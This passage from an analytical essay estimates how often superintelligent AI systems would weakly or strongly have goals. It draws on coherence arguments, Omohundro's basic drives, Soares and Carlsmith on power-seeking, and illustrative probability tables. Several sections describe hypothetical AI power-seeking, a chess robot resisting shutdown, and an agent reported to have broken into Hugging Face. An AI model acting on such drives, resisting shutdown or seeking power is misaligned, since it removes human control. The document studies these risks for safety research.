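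She also expects reformed agents to resemble their former selves, and AI systems that have preferences to start with ordinary ones, such as wanting money, points or clicks. Reform would then make them pursue money or clicks more shrewdly, and would rarely produce an agent that wants only to carry out an exact sequence of twitches. She considers these hypotheses plausible but hasn't properly investigated them. The argument about waste seems the most secure, since it is close to arithmetic. But the two drivers could settle their conflict by agreeing to stay at home, and how often agents do something like that is an empirical question.

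People are the main evidence against a strong force. Grace concedes that it has evidently not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and cites the Allais paradox, a pair of choices on which people are stubbornly inconsistent. In the usual version, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If U is their utility function, with amounts in millions, the first preference requires

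0.11 × U(1) > 0.10 × U(5) + 0.01 × U(0),

and the second requires the reverse.

People may be the only population in which both weak and strong goals are easy to count. Nearly everyone weakly has goals, and probably nobody exactly maximises expected utility. Grace gives some reasons not to apply this directly to AI. Well-designed computers have done things that humans could do only after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. The strength of the force turning weak goals into strong ones also depends on how hard reform is, which depends on the machinery available for it. Humans may also have faced forces in the other direction, since hypocrisy can benefit social animals.

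### Strong at once, or only near the top

In her exchange with Shah, Grace was unsure how strong the force toward goal-directedness is once an agent has any goals. It might be substantial from that point on, or weak except in a few places right next to maximum goal-directedness.

Suppose ten agents have scores from 0 to 1, and an agent strongly has goals if it scores at least 0.9. In one version of the force, every agent above 0 closes half the gap between its score and 1 each year. In the other, agents that score at least 0.8 close half the gap each year, while those between 0 and 0.8 close only 1 per cent of it.

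| | At the start | After five years, if the force is strong at once | After five years, if it is strong only near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three agents | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| Two agents | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| One agent | 0.85 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Agents that strongly have goals | 0 | 6 | 1 |

Six of the ten agents weakly have goals at the start, so the chance that weak goals become strong within five years is 1 if the force is strong at once and 1/6 if it is strong only near the top.

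The shape also determines which agents are worth counting. If the three agents at 0.10 had started at 0, the number that ended up strongly having goals would have fallen from six to three in the first case but stayed at one in the second. So if the force is strong from the start, classifying borderline systems correctly is very important. If it is strong only near the maximum, the fraction that weakly have goals hardly matters, and it would be better to count the systems already near the maximum.

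The difference is partly a matter of time. Even when the force is strong only near the top, agents that start at 0.50 reach 0.9 after 93 years, and those that start at 0.10 reach it after 151. Human history is evidence against an immediately strong force, at least for creatures that can't easily rewrite their preferences. Developers can retrain an AI system much faster than evolution can change a species, so a force too weak to have transformed people might still matter for AI.

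### Agents that leave some choices unranked

Grace equates strongly having goals with maximising expected utility. But the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent might stop wasting anything and still not maximise expected utility. His argument focuses on completeness, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which requires that, given any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.

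Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may not prefer either one to the other. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. If the dollar makes no difference, they have what he calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can describe their preferences.

A gap may leave its owner open to a money pump, but it doesn't force them to lose money. Suppose a collector trades the egg and a dollar for the album, then trades the album for the egg alone. The collector has lost a dollar, though their preferences required neither trade. Thornley proposes a simple rule to avoid such losses, which is never to choose anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Under this rule, the collector keeps the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar they gave up.

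He argues that this rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Such an agent can keep its gaps indefinitely without losing anything to a pump of this kind. He adds that the most careful money-pump arguments for the other axioms, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness, so they don't work against agents with gaps.

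Shah replied with a small theorem of his own. If an agent has a price for switching between any two states of the world, and nobody can profit by leading it through a series of switches back to where it started, then its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted this, but pointed out that having no circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Shah acknowledged that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. He thought Thornley was making a point that Shah had already made in plainer terms, that coherence arguments don't require an agent to have preferences in the first place.

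*Why Not Subagents?* disagrees with Thornley's conclusion more directly. John Wentworth had once written that nothing was wrong with an agent that never trades the pizza it has, whether anchovy or mushroom. He retracts that here, because a system with incomplete preferences can commit itself to more complete ones that do strictly better even by its original standards.

Suppose an agent has two drives and refuses any trade that is a loss for either one. On half of all days, someone offers it a trade worth 3 to the first drive and −1 to the second. On the other days, the values are reversed. The agent refuses every trade and gains nothing. If it commits in advance to accepting them all, each drive gains 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 a day on average. The agent then behaves as if it were maximising the sum of the two drives' gains.

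This works against agents that judge each trade separately. An agent that compares whole plans would see that accepting all the trades is better for both drives, and could choose that plan without deciding how an egg compares with an album. Still, its behaviour in these trades would match an expected utility maximiser's, so the disagreement matters less for predictions than it first seems to. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if one only wants to model an AI system's behaviour, not how it makes decisions.

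Grace's definition of strongly having goals combines pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively with maximising expected utility. Thornley's argument shows that an agent following his rule can do the first without the second. A researcher estimating how often weak goals become strong has to decide whether to count such an agent as strongly having goals.

Maximising expected utility doesn't quite guarantee that an agent avoids worse options either. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) proves this for the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, which derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. The axioms require infinitely many possible states of the world, and they allow an event with positive probability to consist of infinitely many pieces that each have probability zero.

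Suppose a new bet is worth 1/n more utility than an old one in the nth piece, and the same everywhere else. The first hundred pieces have probability zero, so the improvement there adds nothing to expected utility, and the improvement in the rest is at most 1/101. The same reasoning works for any finite number of pieces, so the total expected gain must be zero. An expected utility maximiser is therefore indifferent between the bets, although the new one is better throughout an event that might well happen.

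The result is not a money pump, and for larger infinities the proof needs an extra assumption from set theory. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 conference paper, gives a scholarly version. The problem disappears if the bets have only finitely many possible payoffs, as do any bets a real computer can represent. The result should therefore hardly change an estimate of how often AI systems reform.

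### Patches, and the price of full consistency

An agent that loses money because its preferences are inconsistent may be able to stop the loss without changing them. In a comment on Grace's post, romeostevensit suggested that the more reliably an environment exploits inconsistency, the more pressure there is to become coherent, but that a creature might relieve this pressure with an easy fix against a particular money pump.

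Assistant-Bot could stop wasting money at the gym by refusing any membership that costs more and offers less than one it has turned down. It would then take the upgrade, refuse the evening discount and pay $7. It still wouldn't have a settled value for morning classes, but since it would no longer be wasting money, it would have no further reason to settle on one. Thornley's rule is a general version of this fix.

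Patches make it easy to overestimate how often weak goals become strong, because a patched agent looks reformed if it is tested only on the case where it was losing money. Whether patching is cheaper than full reform depends on how many different kinds of loss the agent faces. If a patch costs $1 and a full reform costs $20, patching is cheaper when there are fewer than twenty kinds.

Bales compares costs and benefits of this sort for AI systems roughly as capable as people. He accepts that developers' work, competition between systems, and AI's own contribution to AI research will probably make such systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be. But he doubts that they will become fully immune, and company boards are one of his reasons. Suppose three directors vote on options X, Y and Z:

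| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even if each director's preferences are consistent, because a different majority can back each choice. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still decide this way. Presumably the danger from such cycles is small in practice, or voting has advantages that outweigh it.

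Bales gives reasons to expect the danger to be small for AI too. To exploit circular preferences, someone must know about them, want to take advantage of them, and have the right things to trade. Most real exploitation instead relies on false information, superior knowledge of a market, economic power or threats, all of which can also work against an agent with perfectly consistent preferences.

Full consistency also takes a lot of effort, which could go into something more useful, such as better financial reasoning. If the agent has a detailed picture of the world, consistency may require an impossible amount of computing, since even thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways. Approximations help, but they have drawbacks too.

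An inconsistent AI system may also have a reason not to build a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor can't have all three preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay to exchange C for A, which the original system would regard as a change for the worse.

Bales concludes that the costs of full immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. He finds it more defensible to claim that exploitation will push AI systems towards behaving more like expected utility maximisers, especially in common situations where the danger is serious. Grace argued something similar. This weaker claim suggests that almost no systems ever maximise expected utility exactly, but that a much larger share could come fairly close in the situations they usually meet.

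### Consistent in some places and not others

DragonGod (2023), in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, goes further and doubts that intelligent systems tend towards a single fixed utility function. Humans and other animals don't have one, and DragonGod thinks systems trained with current methods are unlikely to develop one. On this view, intelligent systems have values that influence their decisions in some contexts but not others. Mammals, for example, seem to value play and friendship for their own sake, although these values presumably evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce.

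DragonGod describes this as low-confidence speculation. A commenter partly agreed, but still expected agents to resolve the conflicts they notice among things they currently care about. Agents could do so without becoming utility maximisers in every part of life, since that would require changes that go against their existing preferences. For example, someone who loves dogs and diamonds might stop wasting money that could buy either, without adopting one formula for trading them off in every situation. This fits the view that the force is only partial.

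Other commenters replied that inconsistent agents can build consistent ones. One argued that humans are already doing this, and that building a coherent AI system is quicker than making ourselves coherent. If so, people's continued incoherence is weaker evidence against a force toward coherence than it looks, because that force could affect what they build. DragonGod answered that people don't know how to design capable utility maximisers, and can produce sophisticated systems only through search processes such as training, which don't yield utility maximisers. A critic responded that one can always put a mind inside a program that evaluates the mind's plans and picks the best. This shows that such a system is possible, but it is little evidence of how often anyone will build one, since the critic also called the method inefficient and a very bad idea for most goals.

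The estimate depends heavily on what makers want, since they may prefer systems that are consistent only within limits. *Decision theory doesn’t prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) gives the example of a chess program that considers only legal moves. It plays far better than any human but never tries to win by hacking its opponent's computer. The post also describes a trading system that copies a profit-maximising trader whenever that trader would act legally, and otherwise makes no trade. This system also maximises a utility function, but the function scores its actions rather than its profits.

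According to the post, AI companies and their customers will probably favour systems like these, because they won't want to lose their digital resources to a malfunctioning agent and won't trust even an agent with good values to calculate correctly. But such systems may be harder to train, because feedback on whether they followed the rules can be slow. A trading firm learns its profit every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers could first train an unrestricted system and then train a second one to imitate it within the rules, though this might roughly double the cost. By the post's own account, the reasons for limits become weaker as systems approach superintelligence. Developers also don't always get the limits they want, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

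A chess program strongly has a goal during a game but has no goal outside it. Anyone estimating how often weak goals become strong should therefore specify the range of situations in which a goal must be strong to count. The rate could already be high if a single game is enough, but there is hardly any evidence of systems with weak goals coming to pursue one outcome consistently in every situation.

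DragonGod asked for demonstrations of systems that become more coherent as developers train them for longer or make them larger. A researcher could look for this by giving successive versions of a purchasing assistant many series of offers like the gym's, some of a familiar kind and some unlike anything in any version's training. Suppose the first version wastes money on 60 out of 100 series of each kind, and the next wastes it on 10 of the familiar ones and 55 of the unfamiliar ones. Most of the improvement would then be patching. A drop to 10 for both kinds would be much better evidence that the assistant's preferences had become more consistent.

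## Applying the estimate to superintelligent systems

Nobody has a superintelligent system to test, so any estimate has to start from existing things or from arguments about what people will build. Fractions measured on existing things are a poor guide, because developers will select superintelligent systems for ability and build them for particular purposes, not draw them at random from those things.

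Selection can change the fraction a great deal. Suppose 10 of 100 existing designs weakly have goals. If each of these is nine times as likely as a design without goals to lead to a superintelligent system, the 10 designs together are as likely to lead to one as the other 90, and the fraction rises from 0.10 to 0.50. If each is instead one-ninth as likely, perhaps because customers find designs with goals hard to control, the fraction falls to about 0.01.

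Superintelligent systems may also come from designs that don't exist yet, which reweighting existing designs can't account for. In 2021, Shah doubted that GPT-3 cared about anything. A count made that year would not have included the kind of agent that broke into Hugging Face five years later.

The chance that weak goals become strong doesn't carry over directly either. In the lecture transcript *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argues that markets and evolution put pressure only on mistakes that competitors are already exploiting. An AI system that can examine and rewrite itself could look for every way it might lose something, and would have an incentive to remove them all if that didn't take too many resources. But the argument assumes that the machine already has goals.

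### Demand and training

People mostly want AI systems in order to get things done, and those things are easy to describe as goals. Shah thought this was a good reason to expect developers to build goal-directed systems unless they made an effort to do something else. He also noted that pursuing a goal is one of the few known ways for a machine to find methods that people haven't thought of, as AlphaGo did when it surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against a champion.

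Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, explains that systems with goals have an economic advantage because they take over planning that a person would otherwise do. A system without goals might do nearly all the same thinking, but a person would have to look at the objective, decide what needed doing, and ask the system for each piece.

The economic argument is at first about the person and the machine together. Shah imagined a person who decides each morning what a machine should do and lets it plan only until the evening. But if the machine is far more intelligent than the person, the person will usually gain by leaving more of the decisions to it. The argument therefore seems stronger for superintelligent systems than for present ones. Even the machine that plans for a single day weakly has a goal until the evening, so arrangements like this do more to keep goals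 from becoming strong than to make weak goals rare.

Training may produce goals as well. If reinforcement learning rewards a coding program only when its software works, training favours any method that produces working software. By contrast, a program trained to copy a human programmer's keystrokes is rewarded for each matching keystroke, whether or not the software works.

Rewarding a program for outcomes doesn't guarantee that it will have goals about outcomes. Shah observed in 2019 that programs trained this way tended to repeat what had worked, and didn't search for the best action in unfamiliar situations. Training also covers limited episodes, so to train a program as a chief executive by this method alone, developers would have to let it run companies for years at a time, over and over. Grace guessed in 2022 that the training methods of the time produced something closer to a bundle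 of reflexes than a maximiser, though she added that existing systems weren't the concern.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also raises the possibility that the most efficient way to develop a useful system involves making it a planner, even if other designs could do the same job. Developers would then build systems with goals without particularly wanting to.

### Long tasks and wanting things

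In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) gives a reason to expect goals, one that depends much less on what developers want. He counts an AI system as wanting an outcome, in a purely behavioural sense, if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably begin to talk about a blender's goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

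Long real-world tasks involve many surprises. A system managing the construction of a bridge will have to deal with bankrupt suppliers and unexpected rock, and it would never finish if it started pursuing something else after each setback. Soares concludes that being good at such tasks and behaving as if one wants things are more or less the same fact. A superintelligent system would have to be good at many long tasks, so by his argument nearly every such system would weakly have goals.

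A superintelligent system's goals may not be the ones its developers intended. Soares compares such a system to humans, who evolved desires that used to result in many children, but later invented birth control.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment under Soares's post that a system can be good at finding ways to get X without wanting X in the sense that matters. If it gives equally good advice about getting Y when asked, its user can change what it "wants" with a new prompt. Christiano pointed out that arguments about danger assume that people can't do that.

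Soares argued elsewhere that nobody can get a complete plan for a hard task in advance, because the world is too complicated. If a research project involves 30 experiments with three possible results each, a complete plan has to cover 3^30, or about 200 trillion, sequences of results. Someone in the same thread suggested asking the system again after each experiment. That works, but the user and the system together keep returning to the target whatever happens, so the pair meets Soares's definition. His argument is therefore strong for whatever arrangement completes a long task, but much weaker for the model inside it.

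Two other commenters offered counterexamples. One was a chess program, which plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop a person from flipping the board. But a superintelligent system, by definition, isn't confined to one domain.

The other example was an oracle, a system that only answers questions, such as what would happen if a government adopted a certain strategy for eradicating polio. One reply was that an oracle able to design a fusion power plant would have to foresee obstacles and revise its design much as an agent would, but in something like a simulation. The oracle would certainly be comparing outcomes, but that wouldn't mean it was trying to bring any of them about. Carlsmith doesn't count a system as a planner if it only generates plans and doesn't use them to promote its own objectives.

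There is a little experimental evidence that agents that handle surprises better are also better at completing long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) proposes that long tasks depend on persistence and adaptability, among other abilities. Agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. But more capable models may do better on both tests, and an agent could adapt to obstacles in a task set by a researcher and still want nothing once the task is over.

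### Superintelligence without goals

Carlsmith also gives reasons why an advanced economy might make little use of planners. Tasks such as translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need planning, at least at current levels of performance, and specialised systems may need less of it than general ones. Developers may avoid planners because they are dangerous, or because a system that plans might deserve moral concern. He also says that most AI systems in 2021 weren't planners with a broad understanding of the world. That reason is much weaker now that agents can work on a project for days.

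Shah's superintelligent expert system would be an extreme case. It might answer questions about medicine, law and engineering better than any person could, without caring about anything. It is doubtful whether anyone can reach that level of ability without training a system on outcomes.

In his 2019 report Reframing Superintelligence, Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each of which does a bounded task. A translation service might need superhuman knowledge of the world, but it would finish once it had translated the text it was given. Some services would develop others, so the collection could keep improving without any one system that improves itself.

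This is hard to express as a fraction of superintelligent systems. Suppose there are 1,000 services, of which 50 are agents that pursue a task until it is done. If each service counts as a system, the fraction that weakly have goals is 0.05. But only the collection is superintelligent, so there is one system to classify, and the fraction is either 0 or 1. The answer depends on whether something directs the services towards an outcome, as managers direct the departments of a company. Carlsmith allows that a planner could consist of many interacting parts that don't plan.

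Other designs try to avoid goals by imitation. Shah gave a program that copies a person as an example of an agent that isn't goal-directed. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, replied that a program can hardly predict what a person with goals would do in a new situation without doing much the same reasoning about how to reach those goals. Shah answered that the copy would then be no more goal-directed than a human. But being as goal-directed as a human is enough to meet the weak condition, since nearly every human meets it.

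Of these designs, the expert system and the translation service would most clearly lower the fraction with weak goals. The imitator and the machine that takes new instructions every morning probably have weak goals, and their designs mainly keep those goals from growing stronger.

### Making the claim true by definition

One can also settle the fraction by choosing a definition. In *The Basic AI Drives*, often cited for the danger of advanced AI, Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless something counteracts these tendencies. His example is a chess-playing robot that will try to stop people from switching it off because it can't win games while it is off.

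"Any design" covers fewer systems than it seems to. In the version published the next year, Omohundro (2008) explains that calling a system an artificial intelligence means "that it has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". He says his arguments apply to sufficiently powerful expert systems, but an expert system without goals wouldn't be an AI in his sense. As Shah points out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Omohundro's paper starts from goal-directed behaviour and derives its other conclusions from that.

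Under Omohundro's definition, all superintelligent AI systems weakly have goals. Suppose there are ten machines that greatly exceed people in almost all cognitive tasks, and six of them have goals. The fraction with goals is 0.6 under the ordinary definition but 1 under Omohundro's, because his counts only those six as AI systems. The choice of definition doesn't change the machines or whatever danger they pose. Someone who uses his definition still has to ask how many very capable machines will be AI systems in his sense, which is equivalent to the original question.

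Definitions based on ability are less restrictive. Stuart Armstrong's *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* defines an AI as an artificial algorithm that demonstrates an ability to achieve goals in varied and general situations. A system could have this ability and use it only for goals that people give it. This definition leaves open whether such a system weakly has goals between requests, as it should if anyone is going to investigate that question.

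### The calculation

Let w be the share of superintelligent systems that weakly have goals, and s the chance that one of these comes to strongly have goals. Let t be the chance that a system without weak goals ends up with strong ones by some other route. Then

P(strong) = w × s + (1 − w) × t.

These figures have to describe systems at some starting point, such as the day they go into use, because any system that ends up strongly having goals will by then weakly have them too. A system could also acquire a goal if someone connected an oracle to a program that repeatedly queried it for the action that would most increase profits, then carried out the answer. The combined system would pursue profit quite consistently, even though the oracle hadn't reformed any conflicting drives of its own.

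If w = 0.9, s = 0.5 and t = 0, then P(strong) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. All the inputs here are illustrative. A proof that every superintelligent system weakly has goals would raise w to 1, but would raise P(strong) only to 0.50. The table gives P(strong) for other values of w and s when t = 0.

| | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| w = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
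| w = 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Someone who is already fairly confident that w is high but has little idea about s will therefore learn much more from studying s than from studying w. But studying w can also be informative for someone who takes Drexler's services seriously and thinks w might be anywhere from 0.1 to 1. If s is 0.5, that range of w puts the answer anywhere from 0.05 to 0.50.

The other route matters most when weak goals are rare. Raising t from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.02 to the answer if w is 0.9 and 0.16 if w is 0.2. So people who expect most superintelligent systems to be tools should worry about what users will connect the tools to. If t equaled s, the share with weak goals would not affect the answer.

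Multiplying separate estimates of w and s is also a mistake if both depend on the same unknown facts. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, competition leads developers to build relentless agents, with w = 1 and s = 0.9. In the other, they build mostly services, with w = 0.2 and s = 0.1. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5, and their product is 0.30. But the chance that a system strongly has goals is 0.90 in the first future and 0.02 in the second, which averages 0.46. The correct s is the chance that a system strongly has goals given that it weakly has them, which is 0.46 / 0.6, or about 0.77. This is higher than 0.5 because most systems that weakly have goals are in the first future.

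### The goals that people have reason to build

Grace argues in her 2022 essay that the kind of goal-directedness economic pressure favours may not be the dangerous kind. This is a reason to expect the opposite relation between w and s.

In her account, the dangerous kind is utility maximisation. An agent that always does whatever best serves some outcome has a reason to control anything that could help, and this brings it into conflict with almost everyone. For example, red cubes could satisfy both someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube, but the two will still compete for the energy to make them.

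A system can push towards an outcome in many circumstances without taking every opportunity to bring it about. Grace calls such systems pseudo-agents, and notes that any physically possible system is at best a pseudo-agent, because maximising utility exactly would take too much computing. She describes a range that runs from a thermostat, through one that also opens and closes the windows, to one near the far end that buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

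Few customers would want a maximiser if it is likely to do something awful whenever they describe its goal slightly wrongly, so they have a reason to prefer systems nearer the middle of the range. Grace compares them to employers, who often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. Because some of the harm falls on other people, she expects the market to favour more agency than is good for society, but not necessarily a very high degree of it.

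Demand for useful agents raises w and may lower s. Suppose that in one future developers build obedient assistants almost everywhere, so that w = 1 and s = 0.1. In another, equally likely future, they build few agents and design them for fierce competition, so w = 0.2 and s = 0.9. The averages are again 0.6 and 0.5, but the chance that a system strongly has goals is now (0.10 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.14, less than a third of the earlier 0.46. Anyone who cites economic value as a reason to expect goals should therefore say whether they mean weak or strong ones.

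Her clearest example of a harmless pseudo-agent is less convincing for superintelligent systems. She imagines a robot made of a huge number of rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", which together keep a house tidy. Nothing in it would ever lead it to reflect on itself and become more coherent. But she concedes that it wouldn't find new ways to tidy or cope reliably with unfamiliar houses, and a superintelligent system would have to be good at such things. Her other example is a system that makes strategic plans to keep a supermarket chain profitable, yet never considers manipulating everyone's brains because it wasn't designed to behave that way. This system could be superintelligent, but its safety would then depend on how reliably it kept behaving as designed.

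Grace adds that the forces towards goal-directedness have finite strength, that disaster requires a particular amount of goal-directedness, and that nobody has measured either. Suppose systems reach 0.6 on a scale of goal-directedness from 0 to 1 before people replace them. That is enough for disaster if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9. An agent's attempts to fix its inconsistent preferences can also fail. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices the inconsistency involving oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, its preferences are still circular.

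### All, most and at least one

An exact value of P(strong) wouldn't be enough to predict how many systems will strongly have goals, because that also depends on how similar the systems are. The table compares ten superintelligent systems whose chances are independent with ten that either all strongly have goals or all don't, perhaps because they are copies of one model. It does this for two values of each system's chance of strongly having goals, 10 per cent and the 45 per cent calculated above.

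| | 10% each, independent | 10% each, all alike | 45% each, independent | 45% each, all alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 10% | 99.7% | 45% |
| More than half | 0.015% | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| All ten | under 0.001% | 10% | 0.03% | 45% |

The expected number of systems that strongly have goals is 1 in the first two columns and 4.5 in the others, whether or not the systems are alike. But similarity makes it less likely that at least one system will strongly have goals, and much more likely that all ten will. Real systems would probably fall between these two cases. If the ten came from three developers, and each developer's systems were alike, an independent 10 per cent chance for each developer would give a 27 per cent chance that at least one system strongly has goals.

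Someone who thinks a single such system could cause a catastrophe should want each system to have a very small chance of strongly having goals. To be 95 per cent sure that none of ten independent systems does, that chance would have to be about 0.5 per cent. Someone who expects other systems to keep a rogue one in check will care more about the second row, where similarity between systems makes things worse.

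### Published probabilities

Carlsmith's report contains some of the best-known estimates in this area. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world that are good enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people.

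In April 2021, Carlsmith estimated about a 65 per cent chance that it would be possible and affordable to build such systems before 2070. He estimated about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 in which people build them, some of them seek power in unintended ways, and humanity permanently loses control. In May 2022 he raised that chance to more than 10 per cent. He called the original estimate highly unstable.

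Neither number is an estimate of w or P(strong). The 65 per cent is about whether people will be *able* to build such systems. His condition for planning is also stricter than the weak condition, since it excludes thermostats and twitching robots. But it is looser than the strong one, since a planner need not maximise expected utility or plan in all circumstances. Some APS systems would not be superintelligent, because a system can qualify by being the best at a few powerful tasks.

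His numbers imply a probability of about 8 per cent (5 per cent divided by 65 per cent) for everything after feasibility: strong incentives to build the systems, difficulty in making them safe, actual power-seeking, and its growth into a permanent catastrophe. If he left the 65 per cent unchanged in 2022, this figure rose to more than 15 per cent. His argument requires only that some deployed systems seek power, and their effects add up, so these numbers are closer to a claim about at least one system than about most.

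The other forecasts he cites are about what machines will be able to do. In a 2017 survey, for example, experts' median probability that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was above 30 or above 50 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. The question didn't cover whether such machines would have goals, so a machine without any could fit the description.

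A commenter under Soares's post addressed goals more directly. The commenter was 70 per cent confident that by 1 December 2025 AI systems would write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop, and 85 per cent confident that, if this happened, systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Together, these estimates give about a 60 per cent chance that a long task of this kind would not need general goals. Others in the thread replied that nobody had said how to measure whether a system is tool-like. One of them thought that measuring this would take new science and that the question of how to do it was almost the whole disagreement.
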